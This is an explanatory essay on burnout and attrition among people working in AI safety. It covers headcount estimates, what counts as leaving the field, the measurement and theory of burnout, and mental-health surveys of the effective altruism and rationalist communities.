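# Burnout and attrition from AI safety work: causes and evidence

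## Who works on AI safety, and what counts as leaving

AI safety work is paid or grant-funded research, policy or support work whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include AI systems escaping human control, small groups using AI to seize power, and easier access to biological weapons. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying their internal workings. The rest is law, policy, advocacy and running the organizations involved. The field is small and young, so it matters how many people leave and why. One suspected cause is burnout, a response to chronic work stress marked by exhaustion, mental distance from the work and reduced effectiveness. People also leave because a grant ends, because they stop believing in the research, or for reasons unrelated to the job. Weighing these causes requires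 counting the people who leave, and that count depends on how we define working in the field and leaving it.

The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also work on safety, as do university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some researchers have no employer and live on grants.

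### Fellowships and communities

Many people enter through a fellowship, a training or research placement that usually lasts a few months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, for instance, brings people to a research center in Berkeley, California, for five months and gives them funding and a mentor. MATS, one of the largest fellowships for AI safety research, began as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The guide cites an estimate by Constellation and Kairos, another organization that supports newcomers, that programs will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows of other kinds. Online courses reach more people. BlueDot Impact, the best known provider, has taught over 7,000, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles.

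Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate".

Kidd organized an effective altruism group at his university before he came to MATS, and his path is common. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, and it has been a main source of the field's staff and money. The rationalist community, which overlaps with EA, gathers around the website LessWrong to discuss how to reason well. Its members were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before most academics took an interest. The field still has ties to EA. For example, EA's opportunities board has a listing for the *Astra Fellowship* that includes increased engagement with EA among the benefits. People can do the work without joining either community, but for those who came in this way, job, training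 and friends may all be part of the same community, which makes it easy to confuse leaving the work with leaving the community.

### How many people there are

80,000 Hours estimated that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs; two half-time people make one), 300 of them technical. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 to 400. McAleese's second estimate, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work.

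He listed every organization he could find, checked its team page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" of its headcount. For the large companies, he worked backwards from their research output. Of his 604 technical FTEs, roughly 90 work at the big AI developers, 130 in university groups, 50 in government and 330 at nonprofits and smaller companies. By this count, the big developers' safety teams, whose departures make the news, employ about one in seven technical safety workers.

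The reliability of these counts depends on who is included. In the discussion under the 2022 count, 5 people seemed a good conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with broad interests in AI. The 2025 table lists 25. Some of the field's apparent growth probably comes from similar differences in who was counted.

The larger error seems to be an undercount. McAleese concedes that he may have missed many company staff who work on safety some of the time, and people who live on individual grants hardly appear in a list of organizations. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had also risen between the two counts (for 2016, from under 50 technical researchers to over 100) and reasoned that, if the pattern held, the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate. McAleese replied that part of the rise came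 from newly added organizations and part from a change in his model. BlueDot's alumni offer a rough cross-check. If nearly 1,000 of them hold full-time AI safety roles, they would make up almost all of McAleese's 1,100, which is hard to believe. More likely, BlueDot uses a wider definition or the field is bigger than he thought.

Later estimates are higher and vaguer. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), Zershaaneh Qureshi notes that McAleese included only organizations that call their work "AI safety", and puts the true number at "a few thousand". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on the risk of misaligned AI. Newer estimates commissioned by the organization remain unpublished. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough tally for the companies alone. In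 *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), she wrote that the people responsible for safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts about 105 people at the first three, including technical and policy staff. Most of the gap is at OpenAI, where Olson counts around 200 people and McAleese counts 25. According to the summary, the column does not define "safety role", and a definition that includes content moderation or routine product testing could account for a gap of that size.

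A few thousand people seems the better estimate for the field broadly defined, while the figure of 1,100 probably covers the staff of organizations devoted to AI safety. The choice of figure greatly affects the attrition rate, since a hundred departures in a year would be 9% of 1,100 people but about 3% of 3,000.

Even a perfect headcount would be of little use for measuring departures, because it records only the difference between arrivals and departures. A rise from 400 to 1,100 could mean 700 arrivals and no departures, or 1,000 arrivals and 300 departures. McAleese's yearly curve is even less useful, since he assigns each organization its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, which he admits makes the early years too high. This method can show departures only when a whole organization closes.

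If the two counts are roughly comparable, nearly two-thirds of the people in the field in 2025 had joined in the previous three years. Most of them had not had much time to burn out, lose heart or use up a second grant, so a low rate of leaving so far would be weak evidence about how long people last.

### What counts as leaving

Strictly speaking, attrition is the loss of people from the field over time, and turnover is the loss of people from one organization. In conversation, people use "attrition" for at least five different events.

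| Event | What ends | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an organization | A job or grant | AI safety work, somewhere else |
| Leaving the field | All AI safety work | The same employer, the same friends |
| Stepping back | Some hours, responsibility or involvement | A smaller part in the same work |
| Moving to capabilities work | Work whose main aim is safety | Often the same employer and the same technical skills |
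| Disaffiliation | Membership of a community such as EA | The job |

Capabilities work is work whose main aim is to make AI systems more able or more commercially useful. Someone who moves into it entirely has left the field, whatever their motive, because the definition depends on the aim of the work. Whether the move is a loss for safety is a separate question. Disaffiliation differs from the other four because it need not involve a change of job. A researcher can stop calling herself an effective altruist, stop going to the conferences and leave the group house, yet keep doing the same work for the same employer. A survey of the EA community would then miss her.

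Stepping back is the hardest to detect. When a full-time researcher goes half-time, the headcount stays the same and the number of FTEs falls by 0.5. An FTE count would in principle reflect this, but estimates based on team pages miss it because they count each person listed as one FTE.

It also matters whether the person chose to leave. People are forced out when they are dismissed, their grant expires or their organization closes, whereas someone who quits for a better offer leaves by choice. Many cases fall in between, such as a researcher who expects her grant to lapse and takes a job at a bank three months early. Her exit is formally voluntary, but she left because she expected to lose her funding. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and a lighter workload doesn't help someone whose funder has withdrawn.

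Whether an absence counts as leaving also depends on how long it lasts. Parental leave, a sabbatical and a doctorate in another subject all look like departures while they last, and often nobody knows at the start whether the person will return. This affects the annual exit rate, the share of people in the field at the start of a year who have left by the end. The rate for the most recent year will tend to look too high, because some of those who left have not yet had time to return.

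### The definitions applied

Geoffrey Irving has left several AI safety jobs but stayed in the field. He led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before joining the British government's institute, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. About two years later, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of that nonprofit, Resolution, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast.

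The departure of AISI's chief scientist counts toward the institute's turnover, but he still works in AI safety. By one measure the field gained from his move, because focused work on alignment made up only about a fifth of his technical advising by the end of his time at AISI, and alignment is the whole purpose of the new organization. He chose to leave, but his account gives no sign that the work drove him out. He calls AISI his favorite job to date and stayed on as an adviser, so it would be wrong to treat his resignation as a symptom of trouble at the institute. Mrinank Sharma, by contrast, said he would turn to poetry after leaving Anthropic, as The Independent reported in *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’*, so both the company and the field have lost him unless he comes back.

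Irving's earlier move, from DeepMind to AISI, is harder to classify. He thought at the time that he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, a view he has since called "a bad take" because there turned out to be far more room for independent research than he had assumed. By his own description, he could have been counted as a loss to technical research but not to the field as a whole. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024, spending the months between on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics, so a census of people in AI safety jobs on January 1, 2024 would have missed him. A census could require absence from two yearly counts in a row before treating anyone as gone, but every answer would then take an extra year.

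The reverse problem arises when a safety researcher takes a general engineering job at the same company. The company records no resignation, but the field has lost one person. The move is a switch to capabilities work if the new job is to speed up model training, but not if it is to maintain the payroll software. Outsiders may not find out for years, particularly where every engineer has the same job title. Few people switch all at once. Someone who goes from three days a week on safety to two has shifted only one day, but the main aim of the job has changed, so by the definition they have left the field.

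It is unclear whether a fellow who never finds a job in AI safety has left the field. A fellowship is funded safety research, so the fellow was, strictly, in the field for those few months and left when the stipend stopped. One can equally call the fellowship training, in which case the fellow never entered the field. The numbers are large enough for this choice to outweigh everything else in the exit rate. If one in five of the 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 found no post, that would be 400 people, more than a third of the entire workforce in McAleese's count. Counting them as exits would make the field look as if it were emptying, when it had trained more people than it could hire. It is better to report failed entry separately and keep "leaving the field" for people who had held a post or a grant beyond the fellowship.

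The available data do not yet allow a clean separation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, lists as an open question what share are still in AI safety one, two or three years later.

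## What burnout is, and why committed people are prone to it

In everyday speech, burnout can mean anything from a tiring month to a collapse. Research on it began in the 1970s with exhausted volunteers in the United States, according to *When work interferes with life*, so some of the first people described as burned out were working unpaid for a cause. Herbert Freudenberger, a clinical psychologist at an alternative health care agency, published the first article in 1974, and the social psychologist Christina Maslach followed in 1976.

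Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, divide burnout into three dimensions: exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy. Cynicism includes distance from people as well as from the work. Maslach originally called it depersonalization, because she was studying health and social services, where burned-out staff turned cold toward their clients. Inefficacy is the feeling of getting nothing worthwhile done. A researcher with all three would start each day exhausted, no longer care whether her paper was published, and believe it was no good.

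The World Health Organization (WHO) uses nearly the same definition in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. In *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), it attributes burnout to "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" and reserves the term for work. Read strictly, this excludes someone worn out from applying for fellowships she never got. WHO lists burnout among the reasons people contact health services, not as a medical condition. It added to the confusion on this point in May 2019, when it announced that it had listed burnout for the first time. It corrected itself a day later, as Rappler reported; the previous edition had also included burnout.

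Some researchers think one dimension is enough to define burnout, and a panel of 50 European researchers and health professionals defined it as exhaustion caused by prolonged exposure to problems at work. Maslach and Leiter object that if burnout were only exhaustion, it wouldn't need its own name. They also cite research finding that workers who score high only on cynicism resemble fully burned-out workers more closely than those who score high only on exhaustion do. This matters for a field that relies on people believing in its mission, because cynicism may be more likely than tiredness to stop them wanting to do the work.

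### Questionnaires and cut-offs

Most studies measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI), which appeared in 1981. The original version, for people in human services, has 22 statements, such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work" and "I don't really care what happens to some recipients" (the people the respondent serves). Respondents rate how often they feel this way from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The ratings add up to separate scores for exhaustion (0 to 54), depersonalization (0 to 30) and personal accomplishment (0 to 48). For personal accomplishment, a low score is the sign of burnout. A later 16-item version drops the references to clients, so it suits programmers and policy analysts better.

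The Burnout Assessment Tool, which Wilmar Schaufeli and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a different definition. It measures exhaustion and mental distance from work, as well as trouble concentrating and controlling one's emotions. Some surveys instead use a single question with five descriptions to choose from, ranging from no symptoms to complete burnout. Researchers usually count anyone who picks the third or worse as burned out.

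All of these instruments produce a score on a scale, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for burnout. In a survey of Danish general practitioners, Brøndt and colleagues classed 2.6% as burned out when they required bad scores on all three MBI dimensions, and 24.1% when they accepted a bad score on either exhaustion or depersonalization. Other large surveys of physicians show a similar pattern.

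| What counts as burnout | Surveys | Share of physicians burned out |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of 27 or more, or depersonalization of 10 or more | 6 | 25.0% to 60.1% |
| Bad scores on at least two of the three dimensions (cut-offs vary) | 6 | 19.5% to 28.9% |
| Exhaustion of 27 or more, depersonalization of 10 or more, and accomplishment of 33 or less | 9 | 2.6% to 11.8% |

Estimates vary even more when smaller surveys are included. The 182 studies of burnout in practicing physicians published by mid-2018, which covered 109,628 people in 45 countries, reported rates from 0% to 80.5%. They used at least 142 definitions of burnout or its components. Schonfeld and Bianchi (2021) cite this count in *From Burnout to Occupational Depression* when they criticize researchers for setting the threshold for burnout arbitrarily. Only 12 of the studies established that the doctors who responded were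 comparable to those who did not.

The popular exhaustion cut-off of 27 is lenient, since a doctor reaches it by answering "a few times a month" to all nine exhaustion questions. The test's authors derived the published cut-offs by splitting early MBI samples into thirds, so about a third of those people counted as having "high" burnout however healthy they were. The authors later called the cut-offs a mistake and removed them from the manual. They have also acknowledged that no clinical research ties any particular MBI score to serious problems in well-being or performance (quoted in Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld, 2024, in *Burnout*). Newer instruments have not solved the problem. Under one tentative set of criteria for the Burnout Assessment Tool, people who have the symptoms only "sometimes" can qualify as clinical cases.

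A burnout rate is hard to interpret without knowing the survey's question and its cut-off for burnout. For example, a recent survey of people in AI safety and other high-impact causes found that 59% reported burnout, but this figure can be compared with a rate for doctors only if both surveys measured burnout the same way.

### Is burnout a form of depression?

Renzo Bianchi and Irvin Schonfeld, persistent critics of the concept, think "burnout" is a misleading label for distress that medicine already has names for, above all depression. In *Examining the evidence base for burnout* (2023), they point out that Maslach's 1976 article described the symptoms and named job stress as the cause before anyone had studied the matter systematically. They think the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) then incorporated these preconceptions. They want the WHO to delete burnout from ICD-11.

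A syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. If burnout is a syndrome, exhaustion should be more closely correlated with cynicism and inefficacy than with depression. *Is Burnout a Depressive Condition?* (Bianchi, Verkuilen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 14 samples with 12,417 people in six countries and found the opposite. The correlation between exhaustion and depressive symptoms was 0.80, where 1 would mean that each predicts the other perfectly.

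That figure includes a correction for measurement error. Questionnaires are imprecise, which makes two traits look less closely related than they are. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. For instance, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.80.

Maslach and Leiter had already answered an earlier study that reported a correlation of 0.77 between burnout and depression. They noted that its burnout questionnaire covered only fatigue and that, by their count, five of the nine questions on its depression scale were also about fatigue, so the two scores were bound to correlate. Studies that used the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) found correlations with depression between 0.28 and 0.61 for exhaustion and cynicism, and weaker ones for inefficacy. Bianchi and colleagues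 reply that removing the fatigue questions from the depression scales barely changes the result.

Other evidence is less favorable to the critics. *Burnout or Depression?*, a paper on a high-stress occupation, compares the 0.80 correlation with the results of Meier and Kim's meta-analysis of 69 studies and 46,191 people, which found correlations with depression of 0.55 for exhaustion and 0.49 for burnout as a whole. Differences in questionnaires may explain some of the gap, and the correction for error may explain more. In *Association of Physician Burnout With Suicidal Ideation and Medical Errors*, questions from three burnout instruments formed clusters separate from the depression questions, except for "I'm at the end of my rope," which belonged about equally to both.

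More correlations probably won't settle whether burnout is distinct from depression, because the two sides draw different conclusions from similar numbers. According to Bianchi and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Koutsimani and colleagues found an uncorrected correlation of 0.75 between depression and total burnout scores and still concluded that the two are distinct. The two sides disagree more fundamentally about whether a link to work makes something a different condition. Maslach and Leiter argue that burnout is tied to a particular job, while depression affects the whole of life. Critics of this distinction reply that back pain from lifting boxes is still back pain. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* reports another concern among those who separate the two, that calling burnout depression treats an institution's fault as an individual's problem.

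Demerouti and Bakker (2025), in *Revitalising burnout research*, write that a diagnosis of depression involves lasting low mood and loss of interest, along with symptoms such as changes in appetite or thoughts of death. Burned-out people may have some of these symptoms, but they don't define burnout. Demerouti and Bakker also argue that the overlap between burnout and depression may arise partly because people are asked to diagnose themselves, and that telling the two apart requires a professional evaluation.

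Among the worst affected, the distinction between burnout and depression makes little practical difference. *Subtypes in clinical burnout patients enrolled in an employee rehabilitation program* groups patients by their symptoms. Of those with the full burned-out profile, 90% scored above the threshold for clinical depression, compared with 69% of those who were exhausted and cynical and 41% of those who were only exhausted. People with the full profile need an assessment for depression whether or not researchers count burnout as a separate condition, and Bianchi and Schonfeld's warning that the burnout label can leave depression untreated seems right. In milder cases the label is still useful because it prompts people to look at the job.

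### How a job wears people down

In the older theories, people try harder to meet the demands on them and become exhausted, then distance themselves from the work to cope, and then achieve less because they have withdrawn. *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a vicious cycle, since the sense of failure adds to the exhaustion.

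Job demands–resources theory, which Demerouti and Bakker helped to develop, explains burnout as the combined result of two processes. Demands are the parts of a job that require effort, such as a heavy workload or contradictory instructions, and too much of them for too long causes exhaustion. Resources are whatever helps people reach their goals and develop, such as support from colleagues or a say in how to do the work. Without them, people's effort stops bringing them closer to their goals, and they disengage. Using only demands and resources, a study by Peterson and colleagues correctly identified more than half of the burned-out employees, and resources were important in distinguishing them from those who were merely exhausted. On this account, if two research fellows worked the same 60-hour weeks, the one with an attentive mentor could end up only tired while the one without a mentor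 burned out.

According to the theory, burnout can also make itself worse. In weekly diaries, employees who were already burned out reacted to busy weeks with more symptoms and more "self-undermining", behavior that creates new obstacles. For example, a researcher too tired to write clear instructions will spend the next week dealing with the misunderstandings.

In Johannes Siegrist's model of effort and reward, strain builds when people put more into a job than they get back in money, esteem, security and prospects. They may put up with the imbalance because they have no alternative or because they expect it to lead to something better. A newcomer, for example, might accept a series of short grants in the hope of a permanent post. The model also includes overcommitment, an inability to withdraw from work that makes any imbalance harder to bear. A related theory, conservation of resources,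 holds that the threat of losing something valued, such as a grant that runs out in a few months, can aggravate burnout before any loss occurs.

Maslach and Leiter look for mismatches between a person and a job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Values are the ideals that drew someone to the job, and a conflict arises when she has to do work other than what she came for. A safety researcher who joined a company to make it more cautious, but now spends her days getting products ready for launch, has such a conflict even if her hours are reasonable.

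Evidence that jobs cause burnout is weaker than these theories suggest. Guthier and colleagues combined 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time, and found that job stressors had only small effects on later burnout. They found stronger evidence that burnout leads to more stressors. Bianchi and Schonfeld conclude that the usual claim that work is the main cause of burnout lacks support. Demerouti and Bakker reply that such analyses control for people's earlier burnout, which tends to be stable, so there is little change left for workload to explain. Their objection is a good reason not to read too much into the small effects, but it isn't evidence that work causes burnout. They acknowledge that only experiments could prove causation and that experiments are very rare. Temperament, trouble at home and illness may also contribute in any individual case.

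### When work is a calling

In these theories, commitment is a resource because belief in the work gives people a reason to get through a bad month, but it also adds to demands by making them harder to refuse. Maslach and Leiter write that the norms in the helping professions are to put others first, work long hours and give one's all.

In the best-known study of this double effect, *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed 982 keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Many felt they were born to work with animals. The stronger this sense of calling, the more they identified with their occupation and found meaning in it. Keepers with a stronger calling were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a high standard. Bunderson and Thompson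 saw that managers could exploit such people, because they would keep working under conditions that others would refuse.

These results come from research on meaning and sacrifice, so they do not show that a calling causes burnout, but they do suggest how it might. Someone who regards her work as a duty will accept more demands and fewer rewards, and both raise the risk of burnout in the models above. High standards add to the risk, because someone with a calling may see a dishonest press release as a betrayal, while another employee might not be bothered by it.

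Robert Vallerand's research on passion helps explain why some committed people stay well. He distinguishes harmonious passion, in which people love their work and can put it down, from obsessive passion, in which they feel compelled to do it and it crowds out the rest of their lives. Vallerand and colleagues tested this distinction in *On the Role of Passion for Work in Burnout* (2010), surveying 97 nurses in France once and following 258 in Quebec for six months. Among the Quebec nurses, harmonious passion predicted a rise in job satisfaction and less conflict between work and the rest of life, while obsessive passion predicted more conflict. Higher satisfaction was in turn associated with falling burnout, and more conflict with rising burnout. The follow-up makes this stronger evidence than a single survey, but the nurses rated their own passion and burnout, and people who are burning out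 may come to see their passion as a compulsion.

Activists describe social pressure to behave obsessively. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015), Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 activists who had burned out. Many described a culture of selflessness in their movements, where looking after themselves seemed self-indulgent given the suffering they were trying to end. Because everyone interviewed had burned out, the study doesn't show how common burnout is among activists, or whether those who stayed well had been under the same pressure.

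Something similar may happen in AI safety. A senior program manager who has worked with people across the field has suggested that burnout there can be high even without the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. If the work might help prevent a catastrophe, there is no obvious point at which one has done enough. This is one person's hypothesis, but it fits the nurses' results. The hypothesis implies that shorter hours would do little for someone who spends the free evenings worrying about the same problem.

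### What would relieve it

Burnout is easy to confuse with tiredness, depression and disillusionment (losing the belief that the work, or one's own part in it, is achieving its purpose). One way to tell them apart is to ask what would end each one.

Rest relieves tiredness. Someone who comes back from two weeks off with her interest intact, and who stays well on reasonable hours, was overextended. A burned-out person may also come back with more energy, but if the job hasn't changed, the cynicism is likely to return within days. Maslach and Leiter suggest a different remedy for each dimension of burnout. For exhaustion, they suggest a lighter workload and better sleep, exercise and nutrition. Cynicism depends more on relations with colleagues and on whether the job fits the person's values. In one program for health care staff, cynicism fell as colleagues became more civil to each other,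 and was still lower a year later. Recognition from colleagues and leaders may help people who feel ineffective.

Depression tends to affect life outside work too, and a depressed person can lose interest in food, friends and hobbies. Changing jobs may help if the job caused the depression, but the person still needs treatment for the illness itself.

A disillusioned researcher, by contrast, may be rested, cheerful and on good terms with everyone, and still think that her research agenda will fail. A lighter workload would not help with that, but evidence that she is wrong could, as could a project she believes in. She may also be right, in which case there is nothing to treat. Questionnaires can misclassify her as burned out, since some count doubts about the meaning of the work as cynicism. The Bergen Burnout Inventory, for example, has a scale for such doubts. AI safety researchers often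 disagree about which research is worthwhile, so a scale like this could classify an honest judgment as a symptom of burnout.

These matches between problem and remedy are plausible but not proven. Maslach and Leiter found very little research on whether any of the usual remedies reduces burnout, and most of the existing studies each tracked a single group of volunteers, with no follow-up. Demerouti and Bakker cite more recent evidence that combining help for the individual with changes to the job reduces exhaustion and cynicism.

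A case from the 2026 Generator program, a summer residency at Constellation's research center, shows how hard the states are to tell apart in practice. One resident arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional path and stepped back from some earlier AI safety work as well. A colleague in the same program thought workload alone did not explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the San Francisco Bay Area made this harder. People there discussed AI safety over lunch and at evening events, and housemates worked on AI.

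By this account, the resident's summer lacked recovery. Working hours understate the demands on someone whose meals, home and social life all revolve around the same subject. The inability to switch off resembles both Siegrist's overcommitment and Vallerand's obsessive passion, so the resident's experience fits the theories fairly well.

It is less certain that this fits the definition of burnout. Burnout is a response to chronic stress, and this happened within a few months, unless the strain had begun during the earlier AI safety work. The colleague describes no cynicism about the work and no sense of failure, so the resident may have been what Maslach and Leiter call overextended rather than burned out. The resident may also have been depressed, or have sensibly decided that this was the wrong life. The relief test would require changing one thing at a time, such as keeping the job but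 moving to a house where nobody works on AI. Returning to a conventional path changed several things at once, so even a full recovery would not show which of them caused the harm.

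## Mental-health surveys of the communities around AI safety

Surveys might show how common burnout is in AI safety, which one resident's bad summer can't. Since 2018, volunteers and nonprofits have run several in the communities the field recruits from. Nearly all sampled effective altruists or readers of rationalist blogs, so they include students, donors and people in unrelated jobs, and miss safety workers who belong to neither community. A 2026 survey did reach people who work on AI safety, along with people who work on other causes, but it was small.

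### Surveys of effective altruists

Danica Wilbanks ran the 2018 EA Mental Health Survey with help from members of EA Spain. They advertised it in Facebook groups, local EA groups and the EA newsletter. They asked respondents which mental disorders they had been diagnosed with, which others they suspected they had, and how many hours of work they had missed in the past two weeks because of their mental health. Sempere (2019) analyzed the 303 responses in *EA Mental Health Survey*.

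Of the respondents, 45% had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, and 71% had either been diagnosed with one or suspected they had one. Sempere compared these figures with national estimates, none of which exceeded about 25%, and concluded that some kind of selection was certain. The data could not show whether it was EA or the survey that attracted people with mental disorders. The comparison is also uneven, because a question about past diagnoses includes people who have since recovered, while national estimates usually count current cases.

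Sempere also checked whether people more involved in EA had worse mental health. In 17 of 20 regressions the more involved people were slightly healthier, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Sempere took this as evidence against EA causing mental illness, but differences in who chose to respond could have produced the same pattern. People deeply involved in EA may answer any survey the community sends round, while those on the fringes are more likely to respond if mental health is a personal concern. The less involved respondents would then have worse mental health than less involved people in general, which could hide a real effect of involvement.

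The 2021 survey had 352 respondents, but its results can't show how common any problem is because the organizers wanted to hear from people who were struggling. They removed four early respondents who said they were not. Of the respondents, 66% said they could use support with anxiety, 60% with depression and 49% with burnout. The organizers did not ask how severe these problems were or whether a clinician had diagnosed them.

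The survey is more useful on access to care. About three-quarters of those who answered had tried psychotherapy, and 61% of those who had received care were satisfied with it. Nineteen percent had not sought care in the past year but thought they would have benefited from it. More than half had never had financial difficulties because of mental health care, and most said stigma held them back only somewhat or not at all. People often had trouble finding useful information about what care was available.

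*2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023) reports on a survey that was open more widely, to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. About 187 people took part, with an average age of 29. Their most common complaint was trouble with concentration (55%), followed by productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%). They rated their life satisfaction at 6.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.3 for the European Union in 2018. Still, 58% called their mental health good or better.

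Jennings and her colleagues advertised their survey heavily among effective altruists interested in mental health, and they warn against treating the results as rates for the whole community. A reader who compared the sample with the general EA Survey noticed that women and highly engaged members were overrepresented. Two of the three designers also worked for projects that offer mental-health support, the Mental Health Navigator and Rethink Wellbeing. These affiliations gave them a good reason to ask what help people wanted, but may also have attracted respondents who were looking for help.

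Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) partly addresses self-selection by inviting people to respond "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". But the title still tells people what the survey is about, and those with nothing to report may not want to spend 15 minutes on it. Rethink Wellbeing promises to publish results on the EA Forum in 2026.

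### Blog readers as a check

Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, and its successor Astral Codex Ten have run large reader surveys. Mental health is one topic among many, so being unwell is less of a reason to take them than it would be for a survey about mental health alone. *Do People Like Their Mental Health Care?* (2019) reports Slate Star Codex survey results on treatment. About 5,000 readers rated their experience of psychotherapy and of medication, and the average for each was 5.7 out of 10.

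Respondents also report whether they consider themselves effective altruists, so the two groups can be compared within the same sample. In 2017, 27% of effective altruists and 24% of other readers had a formal diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2019 the figures were 34% and 30%, a statistically significant difference. An analysis of the 2020 data found no significant difference. Effective altruists therefore seem to be diagnosed at about the same rate as the blog's other readers, or a slightly higher one. This doesn't show that the rate is normal, because the blog's readers may differ from the general population.

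These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a survey's subject affects who answers it. In Wilbanks's survey, 45% of respondents had a diagnosis, compared with 27% and 34% of the effective altruists in the two reader surveys. If the reader surveys were accurate, people with a diagnosis were about 1.6 to 2.2 times as likely as others to answer a survey about mental health. (The lower figure is the odds of 45 to 55 divided by the odds of 34 to 66.) The range is only a guide, because the surveys may not have listed the same disorders and the samples differed in other ways.

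LessWrong's surveys are harder to use because participation has varied so much. *2023 Survey Results* (2024) lists 3,083 responses in 2016, when the survey included questions on mental health, but only 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. A change in the rate of depression between those years could simply mean that different people took part. Participation in Astral Codex Ten's survey has stayed high. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took that year's survey and about 5,500 agreed to make their answers public, so outsiders can analyze them. But a reader of the blog may have no connection to AI, and even one who identifies with EA may work on another problem, such as malaria.

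### The 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described a more relevant survey on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June 2026. His team surveyed people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), AI, animal welfare and the growth of the EA community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. The episode's host, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), puts the sample at about 80 in her summary. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

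Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced in their work from a list. The median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
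| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

In addition, 52% said the challenges hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of them. The 45% includes both people who briefly considered working less and people who seriously considered leaving, and it doesn't show how many did either.

The most common complaint fits the suggestion that moral stakes make it hard to stop working on AI safety. Rodriguez talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and who described clients as living in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. She also described her own guilt that any time spent on board games or a vacation is time not spent reducing the risk. Greenberg suspects that status matters too, because people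 may think their community will admire them more if they work harder. Some respondents, however, said that starting concrete work on the problem had reduced their anxiety.

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described several typical cases, disguised to protect the clients. One is an anxious woman whose previous therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational, which made her feel worse. Another is a researcher who lives far from the field's main centers and has nobody to discuss his work with in person. A third is a recent graduate who applies to several safety organizations, is rejected by all of them, and takes an ordinary job to pay the bills. Fear of catastrophe explains the first case reasonably well, but the graduate's problem is mainly a shortage of jobs. But people who seek therapy are not typical of the field, and the cases can't show which problem is more common.

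Greenberg's survey has the same limitation, in this case because its published percentages combine AI safety with animal welfare and other causes. A person who watches factory-farm footage all day may be distressed for reasons that an AI policy analyst would not share, so AI safety workers could be better or worse off than the average respondent. There also seems to be no separate written report giving the questionnaire, the recruitment method and the number of people behind each percentage.

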